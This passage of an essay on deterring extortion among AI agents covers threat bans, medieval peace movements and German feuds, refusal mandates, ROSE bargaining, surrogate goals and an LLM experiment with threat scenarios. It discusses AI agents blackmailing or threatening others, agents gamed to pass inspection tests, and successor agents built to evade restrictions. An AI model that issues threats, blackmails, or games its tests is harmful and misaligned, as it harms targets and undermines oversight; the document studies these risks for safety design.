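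A great power that expects many disputes with the enforcer has its own reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson find that when both sides have reputations to protect, they play a version of Chicken, in which each keeps daring the other to hold out for one more round. An agent that will deal with the enforcer only once has less reason to hold out.

### Removing the power to concede

An enforcer with a short list of duties offers fewer targets for threats. Nobody could influence Neyman's night watchman by threatening to burn down a library if protecting libraries is not on its list. But an agent can use the list to choose what to threaten. If the enforcer aims to minimise the number of catastrophes, it may exempt one agent from the ban to stop that agent from releasing a plague. The night watchman must also protect itself, so agents could threaten to destroy it.

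The enforcer's designers could avoid this by giving it rules to follow instead of a total to minimise. For instance, they could require it to block every forbidden attack it can and forbid it to permit one attack in order to prevent another. A threat to release a plague would then give the enforcer no reason to grant an exemption. However, it would also refuse exemptions that would have saved millions of lives.

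Losing options can help an actor. In an example from Kreps and Wilson, a monopolist that sells durable goods is often better off with a tighter limit on its capacity, because the limit stops it from producing too much. An enforcer could likewise benefit from being unable to grant exemptions, provided agents know about this limit before they bind themselves.

The limit works by making threats less likely to succeed, as happened when fewer targets gave in. If an exemption is worth 50 to A, and A loses 10 by carrying out its threat after a refusal, A can expect a net loss from threatening once the chance of a concession is below one in six. The limit won't deter an agent that wants the catastrophe for its own sake, or disarm a device that somebody built when concessions were still possible.

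A could also direct its threat at the major powers, which can amend the enforcer's rules by consensus. If five powers had to agree, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of giving in, A would succeed about a third of the time and still gain about 10 on average. A long waiting period for amendments would help more than requiring consensus, because it would give the enforcer time to find and disable whatever A was threatening to use.

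If new exemptions were forbidden after the founding, the founding would be the last chance to get one. By the same backward reasoning as before, agents would have a reason to build their most frightening devices during the talks. The founders could announce at the start that no party would get an exemption by building a new device. Agents would believe this only if the founders could create the enforcer without the support of any agent that built such a device.

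## The Peace of God and the Eternal Public Peace of 1495

Whoever sets up an enforcer may have to ban threats before anyone is strong enough to enforce the ban. Europeans tried this at least twice. From the late tenth century, bishops in what is now France made warriors swear to leave certain people and places alone, in a movement called the Peace of God. In 1495, King Maximilian I and an assembly of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of territories centred on Germany, abolished the right to wage private war.

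### Oaths, relics and a peace militia

In 989, the archbishop of Bordeaux met other bishops at Charroux. Their decrees, which appear in Schlager Group's *Synod of Charroux*, excluded from the Church anyone who broke into a church or robbed a poor person of livestock, "unless he makes satisfaction". They also protected unarmed clergy, but they did not stop warriors from fighting each other.

The later Truce of God also protected certain times. Schlager Group's *Truce for the Bishopric of Terouanne*, an agreement of 1063, sets the truce from sunset on Wednesday to sunrise on Monday. That is about 108 of the 168 hours in a week, so a lord could still fight from Monday morning until Wednesday evening.

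Bishops had warriors swear to the peace on the relics of saints. The relics also drew crowds. The monk Letaldus of Micy describes people washing in a pool near the relics taken to Charroux, in the hope of a cure. A lord who broke his oath risked excommunication and public disgrace. Bishops could easily impose these penalties, even on a man behind castle walls, but the penalties deterred only people who feared them.

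In 1038, Archbishop Aimon of Bourges added an army to enforce the peace. According to the monk Andrew of Fleury, in *The Peace League of Bourges*, Aimon made all men aged fifteen and over swear to uphold the peace and take up arms against anyone who broke it. Priests carried banners from the churches and joined the attacks. At first the militia did well, and crowds of peasants put castle owners to flight and pulled down their castles.

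Then Aimon accused a lord named Stephen of ignoring the peace, and the militia burned his castle. Andrew writes that more than 1,400 people died inside, including locals who had taken refuge there. Aimon next marched against Odo of Déols to make him join the pact. The militia was badly outnumbered, so it put some 2,000 foot soldiers on donkeys to make them look like knights. They panicked and fled along the river Cher. Odo's men killed so many that the bodies blocked the water, and 700 clerics died in one valley.

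Andrew wanted to show God punishing the militia for its cruelty, so his numbers may be unreliable. But his story suggests two weaknesses in this kind of enforcement. The militia could beat isolated lords, but not one with a large army. It also let its commander, Aimon, decide who had broken the peace, and Andrew thought Aimon had acted out of greed and ambition.

Historians disagree about whom the movement served. Jules Michelet popularised the view in the nineteenth century that the Church shielded peasants from violent lords, and Thomas Head and Richard Landes revived it in 1992. Barthélemy (2010) argues against this view in *The Peace of God and Bishops at War in the Gallic Lands*. Several of the bishops were warlike, and contemporaries criticised Aimon and Hugh of Auxerre, two of the movement's main promoters. Bishops were also great landowners, so a rule that protected churches and livestock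 protected their wealth.

Both views could be partly right, since a bishop who protected his tenants' cattle also protected the rents they paid him. Historians cannot tell how much violence the movement prevented, because the surviving documents are patchy and nobody counted attacks before and after the councils.

### The feud as a lawful threat

In late medieval Germany, a nobleman could lawfully attack his neighbour. Zmora, in *The Feud in Early Modern Germany*, explains that earlier historians treated the feud, or *Fehde*, as banditry. In 1939, the Austrian historian Otto Brunner argued that it was a legal way to settle a conflict, provided the feuder followed the rules. Sharp (2024), in *Putting the Violence Back in the Late Medieval German Feud*, describes the usual steps:

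1. The feuder had a legal claim, for example to the revenue of a toll, and ideally took it to court first.
2. He declared his enmity by letter or herald, preferably three days before attacking.
3. He and his helpers plundered and burned his opponent's property, imposed tribute, and held peasants for ransom.
4. When one side had suffered enough, the two negotiated, often through a noble or bishop.

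A feud therefore contained a demand, a harm and a condition, like A's threat to wipe B's archive. Whether it was extortion depended on the validity of the claim, and the feuder was usually the first to judge that. Because feuds had to be declared, these threats were much easier to recognise than a gangster's hint.

Some feuders wanted payment more than justice. According to the Deutschlandmuseum, a museum of German history, knights made travellers feel unsafe so that they would pay the knights for protection. The historian Gadi Algazi argues more broadly that lords ran an uncoordinated protection racket by attacking each other's peasants, who then needed a lord to protect them. But Carroll (2012), in *Review of Hillay Zmora, 'The Feud in Early Modern Germany'*, reports Zmora's finding that feuders tended to come from wealthier families and that most feuds began as disputes over resources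 and rights, so feuders were not simply poor knights turned robbers.

The rules did not always restrain feuders. During a feud in the 1440s between the archbishop of Cologne and the town of Soest, one of the archbishop's captains wrote that women who left the town to bring in the harvest would be captured and raped, "as it is customary to inflict upon one's enemies". The archbishop's troops carried out the threat. Sharp uses this letter to argue that custom could excuse extreme violence as well as limit it.

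The outcome of a feud also depended heavily on allies. Sharp (2022), in *Wars, Feuds, and Enmities*, compares two feuds against the town of Nordhausen. In 1430, the town council executed a member of the Kirchhof family after a highly irregular trial. The family won a ruling from a regional court and recruited princes and nobles, who helped them raid the town's lands until it settled in 1443. The Junge brothers, rich merchants from Cologne, spent about twenty years demanding compensation for their father's death, but they had no noble allies near Nordhausen and no castle to raid from. The imperial courts repeatedly ruled against them, and they got nothing.

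### What the 1495 peace changed

Baumbach notes in *Ewiger Landfrieden 1495* that rulers had announced similar bans on feuding several times since 1467. The assembly at Worms in August 1495 was the first to make the ban permanent. The text, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Imperial Reform (1495)*, forbids people of every rank to declare a feud, rob or besiege anyone, or help others to do so. It therefore bans issuing a threat as well as carrying it out. Anyone with a quarrel must go to court, and the assembly founded the Imperial Chamber Court for this purpose.

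A person who broke the peace fell under the imperial ban, a form of outlawry. Anyone could seize him and his possessions, nobody was allowed to shelter him, and he lost his fiefs for life. The king could lift the ban only after the victim had received satisfaction and agreed. A suspect had to attend a meeting and deny the offence on oath, or he would count as guilty. The peace also cancelled any alliance or privilege that conflicted with it, so nobody had a reason to rush into such commitments before it took effect, as they might with a treaty that honours existing ones.

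These rules were hardest to enforce against an offender with a fortress. The victims or the court's chief judge had to ask the Empire's annual assembly for help, or call a special meeting if the matter was urgent. The Empire had no standing army, and the Common Penny, a tax introduced at the 1495 assembly to pay for defence and public order, failed. According to German History in Documents and Images, the court and the Imperial Circles, regional groups of territories created in 1512, took a generation or more to become secure. In 1555, another assembly made the Circles responsible for carrying out the court's judgments, with neighbouring Circles helping if an offender was too strong for one alone.

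### Three feuders under the ban

The case of Götz von Berlichingen, a Franconian knight, shows how little the ban achieved at first. In 1512, he robbed merchants travelling home to Nuremberg, and Emperor Maximilian outlawed him. Maximilian lifted the ban in 1514 in return for 14,000 gulden, so outlawry was close to a fine for a feuder who could pay. Two years later, Götz captured the count of Waldeck and released him for a ransom of more than 8,000 gulden. Maximilian banned him again in 1518, but Götz lived to be about eighty.

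Franz von Sickingen had an army and kept feuding even after he was put under the ban for attacking the city of Worms. In 1518, he extracted 35,000 gulden from Hesse and at least 20,000 from Metz. Maximilian needed soldiers, so he lifted the ban and took Sickingen into his service. In 1522, Sickingen attacked the archbishop of Trier, who joined forces with the rulers of Hesse and the Palatinate. The following spring, their cannon wrecked his castle at Landstuhl within days, and he died of his wounds. That summer, the Swabian League, an alliance of princes, nobles and cities, destroyed 23 castles in Franconia to punish the supporters of another feuder.

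The last of the three, Wilhelm von Grumbach, had a long property dispute with the bishops of Würzburg. In 1558, his men killed the bishop, probably while trying to kidnap him. In 1563, Grumbach captured the city and forced the cathedral chapter to accept his demands. The emperor outlawed him, and later outlawed the duke of Saxony for sheltering him at Gotha. August, the elector of Saxony, then besieged Gotha with support from the Imperial Circles. The town surrendered in April 1567, and the victors executed Grumbach and imprisoned the duke for life. This time the Empire enforced its law, but August also had his own reasons to act against the duke, who was his cousin and rival.

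### Why feuding declined

No complete count of German feuds exists. Zmora bases much of his analysis on 278 feuds in Franconia, most of them between 1460 and 1520. Carroll asks who compiled the records and why, because whoever kept them decided what counted as a feud. Zmora's figures are therefore better evidence of how nobles in one region behaved than of how common feuding was across the Empire.

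Feuds against princes peaked in the early sixteenth century, when they should have been declining if the 1495 ban itself had stopped feuds. Some historians think that criminalising the feud made it more violent, because feuders stopped following the old rules. That would fit Stigler's argument about marginal deterrence, since an outlaw had less to lose from further crimes. But according to Sharp, the evidence comes almost entirely from feuds between Nuremberg and Franconian nobles, and feuders had already done similar things in the fourteenth century.

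Carroll credits the courts more than the ban. He argues that Germans wanted legal redress, and that an unprecedented boom in lawsuits during the sixteenth century "put a stop to the *Fehde*", though not to the hatred between the parties. The timing of the boom fits the end of feuding better than the timing of the ban does, but people may also have gone to court because feuding had become too dangerous. If Carroll is right, an enforcer that bans threats among agents should also give them a reliable way to pursue their claims. Without one, a ban would leave a family like the Kirchhofs with no remedy.

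Princes and their guns are another explanation. The chronicler Philippe de Commynes, quoted by Zmora, was amazed that a German with one servant would defy a whole city because he could retreat to a small castle on a rock with twenty or thirty horsemen. Good siege artillery, which only princes, rich cities and their alliances could easily afford, made such a castle much less safe. But guns alone can't explain the timing, since attackers had already bombarded the town of Hersfeld with primitive cannon in the feud of 1378–79.

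The princes had also helped cause the feuds. Zmora (1998) argues that as princes built stronger states, nobles fought each other over resources the princes needed. This competition eventually produced a noble elite whose wealth and power the princes depended on. The lesson for an enforcer would be to make threats physically harder to carry out and to give powerful agents a stake in the new order. But this could favour agents that are already strong, just as the ban on feuds deprived knights of a means of pressure that princes could replace with armies and officials.

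Some nobles also restrained one another by forming associations to settle disputes among their members, and Carroll thinks Zmora is right to emphasise these efforts. The Swabian League kept the peace internally but continued to feud with outsiders. Before any general enforcer existed, AI agents could likewise agree not to threaten each other, but outsiders might then face a more united and dangerous opponent.

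The imperial adviser Lazarus von Schwendi thought that Germans had become less violent. In a report of 1574, quoted in Zmora (1998), *The decline of the feud*, he credited better manners, schools and above all printed books, along with the wise help of earlier emperors. If he was right, an enforcer should try to change what agents want, instead of only punishing what they do. But the chronology is a problem for theories of this kind. Carroll raises this objection to later versions, which credit a gradual civilising process or religious discipline. The steep decline after 1520 may also be limited to the nobility. Sharp cites a Saxon decree of 1717, according to which people around Leipzig were still receiving feud letters and some local judges were protecting the senders.

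The courts and the princes together probably explain the decline of feuding among nobles better than either does alone. Courts gave nobles another way to pursue a claim, and princes made feuding more dangerous. The 1495 peace may have helped by giving princes a shared legal basis for acting against people like Grumbach, but the siege of Gotha came 72 years after the peace was proclaimed at Worms.

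An enforcer stronger than every agent would not need the cooperation of powerful members. Neither Aimon nor Maximilian was stronger than everyone he had to restrain, so their failures are weak evidence that such an enforcer would fail. Their experience is more relevant to the period before such an enforcer exists, or to an enforcer that relies on the major powers for its strength. Enforcement may then depend on whether a powerful member happens to want the offender punished.

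The comparison may also be too optimistic about AI agents. German nobles announced their feuds and often had to keep living beside their opponents, which Zmora thinks gave them reasons to limit the damage. An AI agent might hide its threat, destroy something irreplaceable, and never deal with its victim again.

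## Requiring agents that do not give in to threats

A ban on extortion regulates the agents that make threats. A government or an enforcer could instead regulate the targets, by requiring developers to build AI agents that refuse to give in. In the data centre example, A loses money on its threats to wipe archives once more than six targets in seven refuse. A requirement that raised refusals above that level would make the threats unprofitable, even if nobody caught A sending one.

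### Choosing a policy before the threat

Once A has made its deposit, B does better by paying 30 than by losing an archive worth 100. But suppose B chooses its policy before A decides whether to threaten it, and A can predict that policy. A then makes the threat only if B's policy is to pay, so B loses 30 with that policy and nothing with a policy of refusing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, is closely associated with the conclusion that a rational agent would refuse, and that others would therefore not threaten it.

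B also has to keep to its policy if a threat arrives anyway. In updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) explains the idea with a coin toss. On heads, a stranger asks the agent for $100. On tails, the stranger pays it $1,000, but only if it would have paid on heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying, but a policy of paying earns $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays. For the same reason, it would refuse A's demand even after A had made its deposit.

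*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating this kind of reasoning as a theory of commitment. That suits a design mandate, because a developer chooses an agent's policy before any threat arrives. The agent also doesn't need an unusual decision theory. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that an agent that judges actions only by their effects can get similar benefits by committing in advance.

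Refusal isn't always the best policy, though. Let m be the chance that A threatens B even though B's policy is to refuse. B then loses 100 × m on average by refusing. If a policy of paying always attracts a threat, B loses 30 under that policy, so refusing is better only if m is below 30 per cent. If A demanded the same 30 but could destroy something worth 10,000, m would have to be below 0.3 per cent.

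B also has to know what to refuse. Samin's *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* excludes from refusal cases where the other side would act the same way even if it couldn't influence anyone. A tenant should pay the rent, because the landlord would evict a non-payer to make room for someone who pays. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that rolled by itself, but not one that somebody pushed to make drivers swerve. This extends the leverage test to the origins of the danger. If A has rewritten its values so that it wants to wipe archives, B has to find out why it did so, just as an enforcer would.

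### Giving in some of the time

An agent can sometimes give in without making threats profitable. Samin takes the method from *planecrash*, a long work of online fiction by Yudkowsky, and explains it with the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the other rejects it, both get nothing.

Suppose the sum is 100 and the responder considers 50 fair. If the proposer offers 40, the responder can accept with a probability p low enough that the proposer gains nothing by being unfair. The responder then still gets 40 some of the time, whereas it would get nothing from this proposer if it rejected every offer below 50. The proposer keeps 60 if the responder accepts, so it expects 60p, which is less than 50 if p is below 5/6. The table shows the results when the responder accepts as often as this rule allows.

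| Offer to the responder | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | Just under 83% | Just under 50 | About 33 | About 17 |
| 30 | Just under 71% | Just under 50 | About 21 | About 29 |
| 10 | Just under 56% | Just under 50 | About 6 | About 44 |

The same method works in Chicken. In Samin's example, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves and loses 100 if they crash. The fair result is 2 each. The other driver can swerve 97 per cent of the time and still leave the one who refuses with slightly less than 2.

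An agent can give in only rarely if the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat. In the earlier model, where the threatener gains 100 if the threat succeeds and loses 20 if it carries the threat out, threats are unprofitable only if targets give in less than one time in six. For A's original threat to wipe B's archive, the limit is one in seven. If A made that threat anyway, B would lose about 90 on average by giving in one time in seven, compared with 100 if it always refused. So for the threats that a ban is mainly meant to stop, graded refusal is almost the same as refusing every time.

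The target also needs to know the threatener's payoffs, and Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about them to refuse. A threatener therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much it would lose by carrying out the threat. If it would lose 20 but the target believes it would lose 100, the target may give in almost half the time, and the threatener gains nearly 40 per threat on average.

Repeated offers cause another problem. A proposer could offer 10, and then 50 if the responder rejected that. If the responder judged each offer separately, the proposer would get about 72 on average. The responder can prevent this by refusing to reopen talks after a rejection, but it would then lose some honest deals, such as when the proposer returns with a better offer because its alternative turned out worse than expected. Samin suggests haggling until the other side makes its best offer and randomising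 only then. A reader replies that the responder often can't tell whether a later offer reflects new information or a bargaining tactic.

### The ROSE value

Graded refusal depends on an idea of what is fair, and some ideas of fairness reward threats. Under Nash's rule, A could get 47.5 by committing to wipe the archive unless A and B reached an agreement. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses a related solution, the CoCo value. It depends on a contest in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, so a side can improve its share by finding better ways to hurt the other.

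The post's pseudonymous author, Diffractor, later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", as a more threat-resistant solution. For two agents that can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. One agent moves first. It assumes that the other will respond in its own interest, and pays it just enough to choose the response that is best for the two together.
2. The second agent guarantees the first whatever it could have kept this way. The two then choose the actions with the highest total payoff, and the second agent keeps the rest.
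3. Each agent's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two possible orders.

Let T be the highest total the two can reach, and let S_A and S_B be the most that A and B could keep by moving first. A's ROSE value is (T + S_A − S_B)/2.

In the archive example, suppose A's only options are to wipe the archive or leave it alone. The highest total is 0, and neither agent can keep more than 0 by moving first, so A's ROSE value is 0. A gets nothing for leaving the archive alone, and the ability to do more damage would not change that.

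The result changes if A can build a switch that wipes the archive unless B pays 30. If A moves first and arms the switch, B's best response is to pay, so S_A rises to 30 and A's ROSE value rises to 15. A's ROSE value would still be 15 if the switch could destroy something worth 1,000. The ROSE value therefore still rewards A for making a threat, but doesn't reward A for making it more destructive. Diffractor acknowledged this weakness to conditional threats and later described a possible replacement that still needed a lot of work.

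The ROSE value can also leave honest sellers with very little. A reader points out that a baker who has already baked a loaf would get about a cent for it, because he could otherwise only throw it away. Where agents can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE solutions, so the agents would still have to agree on one. Diffractor offers no argument that advanced agents would arrive at a ROSE solution by themselves.

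### When both sides commit

Graded refusal limits the damage when two agents honestly disagree about fairness, but doesn't eliminate it. If A sincerely believes it deserves 60 and B believes the shares should be equal, B will reject A's offer one time in six. The loss could be much larger in disputes with many issues, where ideas of fairness may differ widely. Samin thinks rejected offers probably shouldn't lead mature agents to change their idea of fairness, so such losses could continue.

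In a 2013 post, Yudkowsky proposed that each agent accept a series of outcomes that are increasingly unfair to itself but also increasingly bad for the other side. If 100 each is fair, an agent might accept 98 while the other gets 99, then 96 while the other gets 98. Two agents with different ideas of fairness could then meet at a slightly wasteful compromise, and neither would gain by asking for more. DiGiovanni objects that an agent may not want to take part if it expects its opponent to back down to avoid a damaging conflict, because a milder fallback could encourage the opponent to demand more. The opponent could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the agent had not taken part.

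The argument for refusal assumes that A will adapt to B's policy. But A can use the same reasoning and commit to its threat without looking at B's policy, so B has to adapt to A. DiGiovanni argues that two updateless agents are back in a game of Chicken in which both move at once. In the archive example, A gains by committing blindly if it thinks fewer than six targets in seven refuse, and B gains by committing blindly if it thinks m is below 30 per cent. If A expects 80 per cent of targets to refuse and B expects m to be 20 per cent, both commit, which is reasonable given what each believes, but their beliefs don't match and A wipes the archive.

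Greater intelligence might not fix this. Soto argues that even very capable agents may differ in how much they are willing to learn about one another before committing. *Open-minded updatelessness* adds that early AI systems might commit before they have thought of some important possibilities, and proposes letting them reconsider when they become aware of new ones. That would correct some bad commitments, but threateners might then look for a new possibility that would change the agent's mind.

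DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones. A reader of Samin's post notes that cooperation between targets could be enough to deter threats. A public design mandate would be one way to organise that cooperation. If A knew that 95 per cent of targets would refuse, it would lose about 3 on each threat and would have little reason to commit to making them.

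Some threateners would not respond even to that. A might enjoy wiping archives, or an automatic switch might still be running after its owner is gone. Refusal alone also can't deter an agent that gains more from a reputation for ruthlessness (see *Factors of extortion scenarios*) than it loses by wiping the archive.

### How a mandate compares with a ban

The two kinds of rule would put the burden on different agents.

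| | Ban on threats | Mandate to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs inspection | Agents that could do serious harm, and their devices | Every agent worth threatening |
| How to verify compliance | Look for threats, or for the means to carry them out | Examine the design and test it with simulated threats |
| Effect of an agent that doesn't comply | It can threaten any agent it is able to harm | It attracts threats and helps to pay for more |
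| Who suffers when the rule fails | The target | The target, and anyone who depends on it |

The mandate's main advantage is that an enforcer can test agents with simulated threats instead of waiting for real ones. But the enforcer would have to stop developers from training agents only to pass the test. Graded refusal is also much harder to test than complete refusal, where giving in once would prove a breach. In the 100-and-20 example, an agent that gave in one time in five would earn the threatener an average of 4 per threat. It would give in about 20 times in 100 tests, compared with about 17 for an agent at the permitted limit, and chance could easily account for the difference.

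The mandate would also leave gaps, because A could send its demand to B's human owner, whom nobody can redesign, or target agents that predate the mandate. An enforcer could inspect owners' accounts for payments, but it would then be enforcing something like a ransom ban.

Under a ban, the enforcer can fine a threatener or make it compensate its victim, but a mandate by itself gives B nothing if A wipes the archive. B's users may also lose records they need, though they never chose the policy of refusal. Hostages have sometimes suffered similarly when their governments refused to make concessions. The mandate could let agents give in when refusal might cost many lives, but threateners would learn from that exception which harms to threaten.

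A mandate could weaken the enforcer. Samin argues that punishments that exist only to deter would not work on smarter agents, which don't give in to threats. A reader disagrees, because a state has its own reasons to punish offenders, including discouraging others. But an agent that treated every sanction as extortion might ignore the enforcer's penalties. The mandate would therefore need to exempt lawful sanctions, and agents would need a way to recognise when an enforcer had exceeded its powers.

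Before any enforcer exists, developers could start building agents that refuse to give in to threats. Such an agent benefits its owner if threateners can see its policy and respond to it. This makes requiring such agents useful during a transition, though the requirement is least reliable against threats whose harm far exceeds what the threatener demands.

### Requiring agents never to threaten

A mandate could also require developers to build agents that never make threats. If every agent complied, none would need a policy of refusing to give in. Before an agent controlled anything dangerous, an inspector could test how it behaves when it has leverage over someone, as Anthropic did with its blackmail scenario.

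Owners would have less reason to build agents that never make threats than agents that refuse to give in to them, because refusing can protect the owner, while never making threats gives up a possible source of income. An owner could pass the test with one agent and use another, or ask a harmless agent to build a successor without the restriction. The enforcer would therefore have to inspect successors and subagents too, and stop developers from training the restriction away. An agent that couldn't threaten to retaliate would also need good defences or an enforcer that protected it.

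The definition of a threat would have to be narrow. When an agent uses the graded rule to reject an offer of 40, it gives up 40 to discourage unfair offers, so its policy is a threat under the leverage test. One reader of Samin's post dislikes this feature and would rather have agents negotiate than shape each other's incentives. A requirement never to threaten forbidden acts, such as wiping another agent's archive, would leave agents free to turn down a bad deal.

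## Deflecting threats with surrogate goals

An agent that refuses to give in still suffers if the threatener carries out the threat. A surrogate goal would make the executed threat harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, a business owner who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. Alice announces that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses, Alice wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers.

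Bob could build his agent to care about something that doesn't matter to him, such as whether Alice burns $100 of her own money. The agent would mind this exactly as much as it minds her spending $100 on the adverts. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead. She would be as likely as before to drive Bob out of the market, but if the agent refused and she carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

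According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. In that post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice fears death threats and makes herself care about preventing anyone from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the new goal won't distract her from her other aims unless somebody threatens to create one.

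### When a threatener would change targets

In the archive example, suppose A can threaten either to wipe the archive, which costs A 5, or to waste 5 units of its own computing time. B's agent gives in to either threat 40 per cent of the time, paying 30 when it does.

| A's threat | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe the archive | 9 | −72 |
| Waste its own computing time | 9 | −12 |

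B pays an average of 12 in both cases, but under the first threat it also loses archives worth an average of 60. A earns the same from both, so it has no reason to resist the change. B also doesn't have to estimate how likely A is to make a threat, which it would need to do if it offered A a fixed sum to leave B alone.

Let y be the chance that B's agent gives in to the real threat and C the cost to A of carrying it out, and let y′ and C′ be the same quantities for the surrogate threat. A prefers the surrogate threat if

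30y′ − (1 − y′)C′ > 30y − (1 − y)C.

If the costs are equal, the agent has to give in to the surrogate threat more often, because if it treats both threats exactly alike, A is indifferent and might still choose the archive. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the surrogate threat slightly better for A. The agent could also give in less often to real threats, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this could backfire if the threatener ignores the surrogate goal, for example out of incompetence.

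A also has to believe that the surrogate goal is real. A may doubt this, because B's owner would prefer the agent to ignore a threat to waste computing time, which does the owner no harm if carried out. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the goal is fake and the agent would never give in. To make the surrogate threat as attractive to A as the real one, an agent that does have the goal would have to give in about 44 per cent of the time. B would then lose about 13 on average, still much less than 72.

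An agent that has already adopted a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, since nobody can exploit a goal they don't know about. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. Baumann's later post *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes another difficulty. People often infer an agent's values from its behaviour, but an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal does not act on it until somebody makes a threat. The agent could spend resources on the goal to convince observers, but this would be wasteful. Designing AI systems so that others can inspect their goals would make such spending unnecessary.

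### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties that would otherwise go to war over territory. They could tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100, the first side would win the war 60 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to the first side and 20 to the second on average, while the lottery is worth 60 and 40.

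The two sides have to agree on the odds, but not on a fair division. AIs might settle this by simulating the war and honouring the result. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent, though it notes important differences.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also describe a smaller problem, in which two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Each assistant names one of three time slots, and the meeting takes place only if they name the same one. Each cell shows the first person's payoff, then the second's.

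| | Second names slot 1 | Second names slot 2 | Second names slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First names slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **First names slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First names slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, there is no meeting. Suppose both owners add an instruction to meet in slot 3 whenever the assistants name different slots. Each owner then gets a payoff of 1 whenever the assistants would have failed to agree, and every successful agreement stays the same. Neither owner can be worse off, whatever the assistants were going to do.

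Finding such an improvement can be hard in larger games. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) find efficient methods for deciding, in some cases, whether one exists. Other cases are at least as hard as problems with no known fast general method.

### Programs that renegotiate

An owner may worry that offering a fallback will encourage the other side to hold out. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this with programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiation program works in four steps:

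1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its original strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their original strategies.
3. If the result would be wasteful, it proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If the other program proposes the same outcome, both accept it. Otherwise, they act as they would have without renegotiation.

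The improvement can be modest. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents negotiate over the values of a future superintelligence. One demands half the influence over those values, while the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They renegotiate and agree that each will try to seize control without using a doomsday device, so they still fight, but less destructively.

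DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each player always either prefers to use some renegotiation program or is indifferent. They also show that no player has a reason to reject a fallback that gives it the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome, meaning an outcome where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each owner, so slot 3 meets the guarantee.

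In the archive example, the guarantee would limit B's loss to 30, the amount A demands, and leave A with at least 0. They could achieve this if A spared the archive and B left computing time worth 30 unused. B would be as badly off as if it had met the demand, but A would gain nothing from its threat. Such a fallback never gives the other side more than it would get by conceding completely, so it doesn't reward stubbornness.

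The results rely on strong assumptions. Programs must read each other's code precisely, including how the other would have responded to different programs, and players must choose their programs independently. Players must also be confident that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk defends this last assumption by arguing that an agent can withhold its fallback from opponents that bargain harder against agents willing to renegotiate, so bargaining harder would forfeit the fallback.

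But an opponent might respond only to whether an agent uses such programs, without examining the conditions. The Center also acknowledges that one of the published programs offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation and needs fixing. It thinks the central argument probably still holds when agents commit at different times, but it has not fully checked this.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

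Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat surrogate threats like real ones. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and reviewed them by hand, correcting most. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells David, a restaurant owner, that it will spread damaging rumours unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, ScamCo threatens to burn as much of its own money as it would have spent spreading the rumours. Another version of each scenario contained a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

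In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to ignore harmless threats but give in to sufficiently serious ones. They then sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in, and compared four ways of adding a surrogate goal:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and gave examples of threats that did and didn't count.
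- Fine-tuning trained a model to respond to a threat to burn money as it would to the real threat.
- A three-step procedure asked a model whether the text contained a threat to burn money, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten text. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model making the decision never saw the surrogate threat.
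- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. A model with a surrogate goal should behave normally in these. For example, it should not campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. The table summarises the main results.

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and real threats | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
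|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 percentage points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
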